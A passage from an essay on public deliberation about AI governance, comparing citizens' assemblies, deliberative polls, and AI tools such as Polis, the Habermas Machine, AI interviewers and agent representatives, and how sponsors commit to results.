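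Youngblood's principle is sound, but data centres were a poor case for it. The facilitators had raised the subject themselves, in a role-play where a resident confronts an official about new data centres. Washington counties also have some direct control over them, because they decide many planning applications. Organisers can avoid a quarrel like this by giving members a written statement of the sponsor's powers on the first day and setting aside an hour for subjects members want to add.

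### Small groups, drafting and voting

Most of the work happens at small tables, because few people will speak in front of 40 others. In Snohomish the plan was for five tables of eight, and facilitators kept changing who sat together. Members sometimes wrote down a thought and discussed it with one other person before taking it to a larger group. Drafts hung on the walls, where others added comments on sticky notes.

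The Swiss assembly narrowed its subject in stages. By the end of the first weekend it had eight clusters of issues, which members reduced to five on the third day. Five groups then took one issue each, wrote objectives and drafted proposals. The whole assembly debated the drafts and voted where it had to choose. Members watched changes to the wording on a large screen, so that nobody could alter the meaning later.

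The members made 20 proposals, some addressed to policymakers and others to society at large. They asked for a federal office for AI, an independent audit body, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. They did not propose a limit on how capable AI systems may become or how fast companies may develop them, although 63 per cent of the people who answered the survey were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. In their general message, the members did call for limits on the autonomous decision-making of AI systems. An assembly that chooses its own issues over two weekends will cover many of them in little depth, so a sponsor who needs an answer about the pace of AI has to put that question to the members directly.

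In Snohomish, members voted anonymously on their phones, and a recommendation needed 80 per cent to pass. With 29 people voting, that meant 24 votes, so any six members could block a proposal. Even so, 35 recommendations passed. Members unanimously recommended that the county use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem. They also recommended that the county tell residents when they are dealing with an AI system, and that it have an employee check any automated result that harms a resident and offer a way to appeal.

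A recommendation that the county should use AI as a tool for its employees, not to replace whole departments or types of job, failed with 79 per cent support. If all 29 members voted, 23 supported it, and one more vote would have carried it. Rhodes said there had been a lot of debate about whether the county could afford to keep every employee and also pay for AI that did their work.

With a high threshold, a council knows that very different people accept a proposal. But the threshold also favours proposals that cost little or that nobody minds, so a strict test of job protection is less likely to pass. The organisers reduced this problem by listing several dozen recommendations with between 50 and 80 per cent approval as having "broad support". An assembly on AI control could also print the exact count for every proposal, so that readers could see when one fell just short with 23 votes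 instead of 24, and include a few lines from those who opposed it.

### The exit survey

At the end of the Swiss assembly, 39 of the 40 members completed a questionnaire. They rated the facilitators' neutrality at 10.1 out of 11 and EPFL's at 9.8. They rated respect in the discussions at 10.1 and their satisfaction with the final report at 10.4. On average, members said they saw AI more favourably than before, and the change was statistically significant.

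One possible explanation is that the members had learned about AI. People who know it mainly from alarming headlines may worry less once they understand what it does and have discussed it with people who use it. The members still had reservations, and chose the phrase "AI, good servant, bad master" to sum up their view.

Alternatively, the setting may have influenced the members. They spent four days at an AI research centre whose co-director, Salathé, was their main speaker, according to EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*. Friendly experts who treat people well can improve their opinion of a subject without teaching them much about it. The neutrality scores don't rule this out, because a speaker can seem fair to members who don't know which arguments were left out.

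The organisers could easily have collected some evidence to help decide between these interpretations. They could have put the same questions, before and after, to the 137 volunteers who did not take part, to see whether attitudes to AI were changing anyway that month. They could have tested members' knowledge to see whether those who learned most also changed their minds most. And if half the members had heard a critic of AI before they heard Salathé, a difference between the two halves would have suggested that the speakers influenced members' views.

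### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll includes some of these checks from the start. The political scientist James Fishkin, who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed the method. Organisers recruit several hundred people, give them a questionnaire and divide them into participants and a control group. Participants read a briefing, discuss it in small groups, agree on questions and put them to a panel of experts who disagree. Then everyone, including the control group, answers the questionnaire again.

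The control group shows what would have happened without the event. If support for outside audits rose by ten points among participants and by four among the controls, perhaps because of a scandal in the news, the organisers would attribute six points to the event. Knowledge questions show whether participants took in the briefing. Organisers can also give more weight to answers from under-represented groups after the event, which they can't do in an assembly, where each member has one vote.

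The lab used this method on AI regulation in October 2025. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in a Colorado law on AI systems that make decisions about people in areas such as work, housing and healthcare. Control groups of 273 and 67 people only answered the questionnaires. The questions included what developers and the companies that use their systems should be legally responsible for, so this poll was closer to democratic control than the much larger ones the lab has run with Meta.

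### The Meta and Stanford forums

In October 2023, Meta held a deliberative poll, which it calls a Community Forum, on what principles should guide AI chatbots. It had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and another 1,108 people in control groups. Participants met online for a weekend and considered 38 proposals, each with arguments for and against (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). The table shows the percentage of participants who agreed with several statements before and after the weekend. The changes are not adjusted for any change in the control groups.

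| Statement | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact | 78 → 82 | 56 → 61 | 66 → 75 | 50 → 54 |
| Chatbots reproduce biases in their training data | 48 → 51 | 56 → 60 | 53 → 64 | 57 → 69 |
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user isn't told | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| Chatbots should use them if the user is told and can delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
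| Chatbots should offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |

As in Switzerland, participants came to see AI more favourably. They also became more aware of bias and more opposed to the secret use of their conversations, which suggests that they had learned about AI's faults as well as its benefits. This gives some support to the more flattering interpretation of the Swiss result. But an AI company sponsored the event, and the share of participants who had used a chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points between the questionnaires, so growing familiarity may also have contributed to this shift in opinion.

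The smaller changes may be due to chance. Testing 38 proposals in four countries made 152 comparisons, and about eight of them would look significant at the usual 5 per cent level even if nobody had changed their mind. Unchanged opinions are informative too. German support for limiting chatbots to friendly companionship stayed at 78 per cent after a weekend of counter-arguments, which makes it seem firmer than the same figure from an ordinary poll.

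Results on the knowledge questions were mixed. The share of Germans who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or make things up, rose from 40 to 60 per cent. The share also rose in the other three countries but stayed below half. Only 24 per cent of Americans could say afterwards what kind of data language models train on. Participants can reasonably decide without knowing this whether a chatbot should tell them what it remembers. But scores this low would be a reason not to rely on their answers to a technical question, such as how well a safety test works.

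Later forums were smaller. In October 2024, 887 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, and another 1,033 formed a control group, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). Participants supported agents that remember past conversations and respond to emotional cues, especially if users stay in control. In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and the AI company Cohere took part in a joint forum with 503 people from India and the United States. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were happy to let agents do low-risk tasks. They were cautious about medical and financial tasks, but more open to them if the user had to approve the final step.

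Meta published the first results on chatbots in April 2024. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024) said the aim was for other companies, researchers and governments to benefit too. In March 2026, Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credited the forum with shaping Meta's notices to users about AI activity, its approach to chatbot memory, and a more neutral default style for its AI agents. These decisions match what participants wanted, but rival chatbots were gaining memory in the same period, so Meta might have made similar choices without the forum.

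Romantic conversations are a harder test, because following the public's answer could have lost Meta some users. More than 70 per cent of participants in every country wanted chatbots to stick to friendly companionship. Yet in August 2025 Reuters revealed internal guidelines that had allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" chats even with children (Jackson, 2025, *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*). Meta changed the policy only after the leak to the press, although the forum had given it a clear answer almost two years earlier.

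### Self-selection, dominant speakers and steering

Critics of mini-publics often say that the people who take part are unusual. The 2023 Meta forum shows that this can be true even when the sample seems representative. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its opt-in online panels. About a third were interested in the forum, and 39 per cent of those it invited took part. Chang and colleagues call the participants "highly representative". But 60 per cent of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, while a Pew Research Center survey in summer 2023 found that only about 18 per cent of American adults had used ChatGPT.

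The control group doesn't solve this problem, because its members had also said they were interested. Comparing participants with them can only show that participants resembled other volunteers. A better comparison would be with the nearly 11,000 people who answered the first survey but weren't interested.

How much the bias matters depends on the question. Users and non-users of chatbots generally held similar views, so the error would be small for many questions. But in the United States, users were 20 to 30 percentage points more in favour of letting people use chatbots in any way they like, including for romance. If users made up 60 per cent of the sample but 18 per cent of the population, a 25-point gap would lead the organiser to overstate public support by about 10 points. Organisers should make the same calculation for any trait that seems to affect opinions before they report what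 the public wants.

Confident speakers may also dominate the discussion. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker put people in groups of five and varied the number of women and the voting rule. Under majority rule, outnumbered women spoke much less than their share. The gap disappeared when such groups had to be unanimous, presumably because the men then needed the women's agreement. High thresholds like the one in Snohomish may have a similar effect, though 80 per cent still lets a group ignore one or two people.

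Groups can also push their members towards extremes. In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had liberals discuss politics with other liberals and conservatives with other conservatives, and both sides became more extreme. Mini-publics try to prevent this by mixing people with different views and giving them opposing arguments, and the mixing seems to help. *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), by Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn, examined small groups in 21 deliberative polls and found no strong or regular tendency for groups to become more extreme or to move towards the views of their more privileged members. Fishkin has a stake in that result, but it rests on many groups and topics.

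The Meta forum fits this pattern, with some exceptions. In Spain, men started out 19 points more favourable than women to letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots, but the gap shrank to 12 points as women moved towards the men's position. In Brazil, the gap between men and women over humanlike chatbots grew from 7 points to 14. Neither change proves that anyone dominated a discussion, but organisers who see women moving towards men's views on many questions should check who spoke most. The Meta forum used software to manage the queue of speakers and prompt those who had said nothing. A human facilitator can do the same with a list of names and a stopwatch, and should publish how speaking time was divided.

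Steering by organisers is the hardest objection to answer, because it can happen without anyone behaving badly. In the Everett Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*, Youngblood said that members "start with a blank page". Members did choose the wording, but two councilmembers had suggested the topic and the facilitators kept members to it. In Switzerland, one proposal asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL, the organiser's university, as an example. That may well have been the members' own idea, since 57 per cent of the people surveyed beforehand trusted universities to develop AI responsibly. But an opponent of the funding will point out who organised the event, and a different host would have avoided the suspicion of steering.

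Participants in deliberative polls have less room to resist, because they can't rewrite the questions. In Meta's poll, the company chose the countries, and the 38 proposals dealt with how chatbots behave towards users. The Snohomish members who cared about data centres got an appendix, but a participant who thought that Meta shouldn't release a certain chatbot at all had no way to put this to a vote.

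Outside evaluation helps with both forms if the evaluator sees the whole process and publishes the findings. Civic Genius arranged for another organisation, FIDE North America, to evaluate its assembly, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*. Organisers can also let members choose one or two witnesses, and keep a public list of every request they refuse.

### Choosing between the two forms

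| | Citizens' assembly | Deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|
| People | 29 to 40 in these cases | About 250 to 1,550 |
| Time for each person | Four to six days | About a weekend |
| Main costs | Facilitators, venue, payment, travel and childcare | Polling firm, two questionnaires, control group and online platform |
| Output | Recommendations in members' own words | Measured opinions on fixed questions |
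| Main weakness | Too few people to estimate public opinion | Less time for each question, and no new options |

Assemblies cost more per participant than deliberative polls. Climate Assembly UK, which met over six weekends in 2020, had a budget of £520,000 for 108 members, or about £4,800 each. Most of an assembly's cost is the staff who recruit members and prepare and facilitate the meetings. Organisers save little by cutting payments to members. In Snohomish, paying 40 people $500 each would have come to only $20,000. An online poll needs no venue or hotel rooms, but its organisers have to pay for a large sample and a control group.

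The sessions also take up only a small part of the schedule. The Snohomish council passed its resolution of support in the summer of 2025, and members were to present their recommendations in July 2026. Meta's 2023 forum took a weekend, but the results came out almost six months later. An organiser who wants to influence a bill should plan backwards from the date of the committee's vote.

The Meta forum had little time for each of its 38 proposals. Even if a group of ten had talked for ten hours, it would have had about 16 minutes per proposal, or about a minute and a half per person. That is enough time to react to a well-prepared option but not to invent a better one. The Swiss members had four days to write 20 proposals and could change a sentence when somebody spotted a problem with it.

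The two forms can therefore work in sequence. An assembly of 40 people could spend two weekends writing three or four versions of a law on how long companies must wait before using a new model for research, including any exceptions and safeguards they think necessary. A deliberative poll of 400 people could then hear the arguments for each version and say which ones they would accept. The larger sample would reduce the margin of error from about 15 points to 5, if it were close to random, and a control group would show how much the discussion had changed people's minds. The assembly would have to finish a few months before the poll, and Anthropic and OpenAI should not choose the questions for either.

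## Using AI to bring many more people into deliberation

A deliberative poll of 400 people leaves out nearly everyone, and each extra discussion group needs more facilitators and more of people's free time. Software can do some of this work by mapping opinions from votes, drafting statements for a group, interviewing people one at a time, or representing people who are absent.

| Use | What each person does | What the software does | Do people hear each other's reasons? |
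|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion map | Votes on short statements | Groups people who vote alike and finds statements that every group accepts | Only as one-line statements |
| Group statement | Writes an opinion and a critique | Drafts a text the group might accept | Only through the draft |
| Interview | Answers a chatbot's questions | Asks follow-up questions and sorts the answers | Only if the organiser shows them |
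| Agent | Gives an interview, then leaves | Argues on the person's behalf | No |

People do not argue with each other directly in any of these, so an organiser who uses them still has to decide where that will happen.

### Mapping opinions with Polis

Polis is an open-source web tool that dates from 2012. Visitors see one short statement at a time and can agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit statements for others to vote on, but can't reply to anyone, which leaves little room for quarrels. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* how the software uses the votes to sort participants into groups. It uses older statistical methods that don't analyse the text of the statements.

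1. It makes a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Polis fills each gap with the statement's average vote, and leaves out people who voted on fewer than seven statements.
2. It reduces the table to a flat map by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which people differ most. People who vote alike appear close together.
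3. It divides the map into two to five groups by k-means clustering, which assigns each person to the nearest group centre. It chooses the number of groups that separates people most clearly.
4. It estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement as (*A* + 1) / (*N* + 2), where *A* is the number of agreements and *N* the number of votes. It then multiplies the groups' shares together to get a score for cross-group agreement.

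Suppose one group has 300 people and another has 100. If 90 per cent of the large group and 20 per cent of the small one agree with a statement, it has 72.5 per cent support overall, but Polis gives it a score of about 0.18. A statement that 65 per cent of each group agree with scores about 0.42. Polis therefore ranks the second statement higher, although fewer people agree with it.

In 2015 Taiwanese volunteers used Polis to discuss whether Uber should operate there, as part of a consultation process called vTaiwan. Nearly 2,000 people took part, and 1,238 people and 98 statements remained after filtering. They split into one group for Uber and one against it, but both wanted drivers to have liability insurance. Nearly everyone, including the taxi drivers, saw Uber's arrival as a chance to improve transport. In vTaiwan, such results go to face-to-face talks before the government drafts rules.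 The government has since withdrawn its direct support, and the volunteers' events now attract about 50 people each, according to People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*.

Organisers can easily read too much into the groups that Polis finds. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations. Because the software looks for at least two groups, it can make people who broadly agree look like rival camps. It also builds each new map from the previous one, so the result depends partly on the order in which votes arrive. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations. He doesn't claim that his numbers are better, but an organiser shouldn't announce that "the public has three camps" just because Polis found three groups. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges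 in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, adds that the method can put people in a group whose centre is far from their own views.

Polis also influences which statements get votes, because it uses a weighted draw to choose which ones to show people. Under its usual formula, a statement with ten agreements has 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar one with ten disagreements. This weighting saves people's time, but an unpopular view may reach few of the people who share it.

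Gelauff found that a typical participant cast about 30 votes in four minutes, and fewer than one in ten came back. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls this "a minimally reflective process". Such voting works better as preparation for deliberation than as a substitute. Austria's 2022 climate assembly, for example, ran alongside five Polis conversations with more than 5,000 participants. An assembly on AI could use Polis to find minority views that its members might not hold. If 5 per cent of people hold a view, about 50 of 1,000 voters should share it, and the organisers could look for witnesses among them.

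### Drafting statements a group can accept

Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" writes a statement that people with different views might all endorse. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who studied how people reach agreement through reasoned discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Most groups had about five people, and each question took about 15 minutes:

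1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system holds a simulated election with those rankings as ballots.
4. The group members rank the best drafts themselves and write critiques of the winner.
5. The system revises the statement in the light of the critiques, and the members rank the new versions.

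The experiments had 5,734 participants. Most came from an online crowdsourcing platform, and a separate sample that matched the UK population took part in a virtual citizens' assembly. To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. They gave the mediators some training and promised them a bonus for good statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest margin over amateur mediators, and the study didn't include professional facilitators. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority view.

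The critiques helped, since participants preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. Members' opinions also moved closer together, which didn't happen when people exchanged views without the machine. However, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the first drafts reflected majority and minority views in proportion, but the revised ones gave the minority too much weight. Some organisers may want that, but a minister who took the text for the majority's opinion would be misled.

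Another objection is that consensus is the wrong goal for the machine. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a critic, Volpe, who argues that Habermas never thought people should organise a discussion around reaching consensus. In practice, seeking consensus may produce a bland statement. If three members want a 60-day wait before companies use new models for research, one wants no wait and one wants a worldwide halt, all five might endorse "AI development should proceed with appropriate care". A legislator would learn more from the disagreement, so the organisers should print the rejected options and the votes beside any agreed statement.

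AI mediation may also change who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, and AI sceptics were especially reluctant. An assembly on controlling AI needs sceptics to take part, so its organisers should offer a human facilitator.

Even light editing by AI can distort what people say. vTaiwan once had AI remove emotional wording from participants' statements about fraud. One statement contained a Mandarin word for "driver" that can also mean someone who collects cash for money launderers, and the AI changed it to "Basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which confused local readers. The volunteers now have participants vote on whether AI summaries describe their views correctly, a check that any assembly could copy.

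### Interviewing tens of thousands of people

In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The interviews took one week and covered 159 countries and 70 languages, according to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026).

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) shows how such interviews can contribute to a group decision. The interviewer spoke with each person for about 45 minutes, asking a fixed list of questions about their life and views on work policy, with follow-up questions when there was time. A language model then picked out relevant experiences and predicted how strongly the person would support each proposal. Participants could see everyone's predicted position on a chart, hear recordings of people explaining their experiences, and correct the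 prediction about themselves.

In an experiment with 181 people, every participant saw decisions that went against their preferences. Those who had explored the chart and recordings trusted the process more and found the decisions more legitimate than those who had not. They also understood the other side better, but were not consistently more curious about it or willing to talk to it. The result suggests that organisers should let people hear one another's answers instead of just sending a summary to the sponsor.

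Anthropic's 81,000 interviews covered a narrow group, because everyone interviewed used Claude. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point, but that figure doesn't apply to a sample drawn from one company's users. More interviews with Claude users would not reveal what people who avoid AI think of it. A model that can persuade people might also influence the answers it collects.

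Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that automated summaries tend to lose uncommon views and make people sound more united than they are. He recommends showing participants how the software classified their answers and letting them object. Organisers can also have people read 500 random transcripts before seeing the software's summary, then check whether the summary omits any views they found. A view held by 2 per cent of respondents should appear in about ten of those transcripts.

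### Agents that deliberate on a person's behalf

An AI agent could attend many more discussions than the person it represents. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in three experiments. Each agent interviews one person about a topic and then discusses it with other agents, sending one message per round. A separate "Policy Writer" model revises a draft policy during the discussion.

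The researchers first ran 1,000 deliberations in which language models also played the people. The agents had to write rules for AI swarms and proposed, for example, protecting agents that report other agents' dangerous behaviour. But the agents always agreed at the earliest opportunity, and the simulated people were easily satisfied. Real people disagree more, so the researchers switched to dividing a budget among four priorities, a task in which somebody has to lose.

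They then ran 5,947 simulated budget deliberations in which the agents were randomly assigned different instructions. They measured an agent's influence by how closely the final budget matched what its simulated person wanted. If the person wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group chose 25 per cent for each, 20 per cent of the money would go to different items than the person wanted, and the match score would be 80.

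Agents had more influence if their person told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or ask for specific numbers. Speaking later in the round also helped. Agents running on Claude had more influence than the others, and those running on a Mistral model had less. It made no significant difference whether an agent argued analytically or through personal stories.

Two people with the same wishes could have unequal influence because one knew how to instruct an AI agent. Campaign groups could send their supporters the best instructions, and companies could sell more forceful agents. If everybody used the same tricks, the advantage would disappear, but the agents would be less cooperative. Confident speakers also dominate human meetings, but a facilitator can notice this and interrupt.

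An organiser can give every agent the same model, message length and level of cooperation, and change the speaking order each round. People could show how strongly they feel about a priority by dividing 100 points among the options, and everyone could see and count the points. The organiser should also publish how closely the result matched the wishes of different groups, such as older people or people who rarely use AI.

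### What 746 people thought of their agents

In the last experiment, 746 Americans tried three ways of dividing an AI safety budget, in random order:

- **Direct discussion:** the person debated with four AI agents.
- **Representation:** the person's own agent interviewed them and then debated with the other agents.
- **Single AI:** one model interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone, also using four simulated interviews.

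People liked direct discussion best, rating it 7.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.9 for representation and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that representation closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in fairness. The difference in fairness between direct discussion and representation was not statistically significant.

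The 68 per cent comes from a questionnaire that participants completed after each process. The average scores out of 10 give a lower figure of about 53 per cent, because direct discussion scored 1.5 points higher than the single AI, while representation by an agent scored 0.8 points higher. The figure is 40 per cent when based on ratings given during the discussions. Participants clearly preferred an agent to a single AI, but how close representation came to direct discussion depends on the measure.

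The other discussants were AI agents even in the direct discussion, so none of the 746 people talked to another participant. The study therefore compares two ways of dealing with AI and doesn't show how an agent compares with a citizens' assembly. Participants split evenly when asked whether they would prefer an agent or a discussion with other humans, but they had experienced only the agent.

Participants also changed their own budgets more after direct discussion (15.4 percentage points on average) than after being represented by an agent (13.9). The difference is small, but changing one's mind is one of the main purposes of deliberation, and an agent can't do it for somebody else. One participant felt that the agent had been "steamrolled". People with less cooperative agents liked representation more relative to direct discussion, so the fairest settings may not be the most popular.

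Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could also discuss information that companies can't share with the public. For example, an agent might read the redacted parts of METR's report on Anthropic. But the person it represented couldn't check how the agent had used them, and the company would probably insist on running the agent itself. Two human reviewers with opposed views would be easier to trust.

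### The Habermolt website

Habermolt is a public website where agents represent real users over a longer period. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reported in May that 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and can then join new discussions without asking the user. Agents write and rank possible group statements, and users can correct anything their agents do in their name.

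The agents' opinions were too alike. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 began with the same phrase. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745 (1 means identical), compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed the user on the topic. Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, but the difference suggests that a model given little information about a user writes what it would have written without any. This may partly explain why participants in the study by Anthis and colleagues, where every agent began with an interview on the topic, generally felt that their agents represented them accurately.

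Only 8 of 91 users had ever corrected their agent by revising an opinion, although the site emailed them each week about something their agent had done. Some of the others were probably satisfied, but some may never have looked at what their agent was saying. An organiser could require people to approve each opinion before it is counted. Fewer people would take part, but they would all know what they had supported.

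Habermolt also produced bland consensus statements. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using language models as judges. The site's own method best represented the agents' views, but its statements contained few practical details. A single model told to be specific wrote the most usable statements, but they represented the agents' views less well.

### Landemore's plan for a global consultation

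In August 2026 Landemore proposed using AI companies' own products to consult much of the world. ChatGPT and Meta AI each had about a billion monthly users, and Google's Gemini had more than 900 million. She thinks a worldwide series of in-person assemblies would be better but may take too long, so her plan has three tiers:

1. Within months, AI models ask users what they want from the technology, what it should never do and who should govern it. The models draft a short statement of principles and show where regions disagree.
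2. People from around the world then discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, lead to a global assembly that can ratify, change or replace the text. She and Tang had already called for a global assembly, which they also see as a possible witness between rival states.

The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which courts cannot enforce but governments and campaigners cite.

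She admits that the companies' users don't represent humanity, but points out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. Those corrections took many decades, though, and her plan assumes there is little time. The first draft could also influence what follows, because people tend to edit a text instead of starting again. One safeguard would be an expiry date, so that the draft lapses unless the global assembly adopts it.

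The models are a second weakness. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 frontier models with surveys of people in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or individualist than any society. She suggests having several models debate to create a record of their disagreements. That would make the process easier to check, but may not widen the range of values much. On Habermolt, agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider variety of models, wrote opinions just as similar to one another as those written by the site's own agents.

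Her third concern is that the companies would control the process, because they would host the questions, the models and the data. A company is unlikely to ask a billion customers whether it should delay its next product. Landemore, who advised OpenAI on an earlier public-input programme, wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies don't own the result. It would be safer to involve an independent body from the start. It could write the questions, hold a copy of the answers and have several teams summarise them separately.

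### Whether AI replaces the people it speaks for

In *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay series by Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues (2025), Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels object to simulations that replace real participation. A simulated citizen can't complain that the simulation is wrong, refuse to cooperate or vote the sponsor out. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes a broader objection from Oleart and Palomo Hernández, who argue that technical fixes take the politics out of participation and bypass the organisations that usually speak for people. A union, for example, can call a strike, which gives workers more power than telling a chatbot that they fear for their jobs.

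The usual reply is that the realistic alternative is often no participation at all. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to supplement human input on the many decisions for which nobody would have organised a discussion. This is a good argument when time is very short. The White House accord came seventeen days after Amodei's essay, and the signatories would have known more if a few thousand people had been interviewed in that time.

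The argument is weaker when the sponsor could have held an assembly but chose something cheaper. A poor substitute can be worse than nothing if it lets a company claim public approval it doesn't have. Before accepting an AI consultation, critics can ask the sponsor what it would have done without the software, and whether it will still pay for a human assembly on the most important questions.

Organisers should publish separate counts of the people who discussed the issue with each other, those who only voted or answered questions, those represented by an AI agent, and any simulated people. Otherwise, "a million participants" could mean any of these.

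## Getting governments and companies to act on the result

A public deliberation can involve a million people and still change nothing if nobody with power has promised to act on the result. That promise matters most when the sponsor dislikes the result, so organisers should settle its terms before they recruit participants.

### Five degrees of force

The weakest promise is publication. The sponsor puts the report online, and journalists or opposition parties may use it, but officials can ignore it.

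Officials who must reply to recommendations can still reject them all, but they have to explain why. When the Irish parliament set up its citizens' assembly in 2016, its resolution committed the government to answer each recommendation. If the government accepted one that needed a referendum, it also had to say when it expected to hold the vote.

A guaranteed vote forces legislators to take a public position, which the Senate never had to do on Warner's AI bill in September 2026.

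A referendum lets all voters decide. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked 160 citizens to review its voting system, and promised to put any new system they proposed to a referendum. The next year 57.7 per cent of voters supported the citizens' proposal, but it failed because the government had set the threshold at 60 per cent.

Within agreed limits, a mini-public with delegated power can make decisions that take effect without anyone else's approval. Legislatures rarely grant such power, and many constitutions would not let them hand over lawmaking.

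### Grading a process with the Democracy Levels

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for how much power an organisation has given up. They modelled it on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. It starts from an authority that can decide alone, such as a company's executives:

- **L0:** The authority decides alone.
- **L1:** A democratic process informs the authority, which chooses when to hold it, what to ask and how to interpret the answer.
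- **L2:** The process produces a decision that is ready to implement. It takes effect by default unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance.
- **L3:** The decision is binding, provided that it is feasible and within the agreed remit.
- **L4:** Binding processes start automatically when a set condition is met, for example when a company wants to deploy a new model.
- **L5:** The democratic system also decides when and how to use such processes, under its own checks and balances.

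The five degrees of force fit the scale unevenly.

| Promise | Level | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | L1 | Nobody in office reads the report |
| Duty to reply | L1 | The reply is late, or lists policies already under way |
| Guaranteed vote | L1, or L2 if the proposal passes unless legislators reject it | Legislators weaken the text before voting |
| Binding referendum | L3 | The government rewrites the question or sets a high threshold |
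| Delegated power | L3 to L5 | The remit leaves out the decisions that matter |

Nearly all real cases are at L1, and an L1 report that nobody answered gets the same rating as one that a minister answered line by line. Some institutions combine features from different levels. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of citizens drawn by lot has chosen the topics for citizens' assemblies since 2019, which resembles L4. But the regional parliament only has to discuss the recommendations and justify any refusal, which is L1.

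A level shows only how much power has moved, so Ovadya and colleagues also assess the quality of the process, the authority's ability to commit itself, and public trust. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep individual posts, shows why these other measures are needed. Ovadya and colleagues grade the board's rulings on posts L4, because Meta has to follow them, and its policy advice L1. But Meta did not design the board to represent the public, so the L4 grade means that power moved from executives to a small group of appointed experts.

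The Snohomish County assembly on AI deserves an L1 because the council chose the subject and kept the power to make every decision. Its members, though, were roughly representative of the county. Its main weakness on the other measures is that the council made the promise, but the county executive's staff run most of the AI systems, and the executive kept them away from the sessions.

A higher level isn't always better, because an authority that binds itself to a badly informed or unrepresentative process is stuck with a bad decision. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a decision could be binding for two years, or until a model passes a particular benchmark. Such a limit would suit AI, where the facts behind a decision may change within months.

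### Official consultations in three countries

Governments consult the public on AI far more often than they convene assemblies. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared one consultation each in the United States, Colombia and Australia. The rates per million people in the table are approximate.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Open-weight models | Draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | Discussion paper on responsible AI |
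| Comment period | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 |
| Responses | 326 | 73 | 510 |
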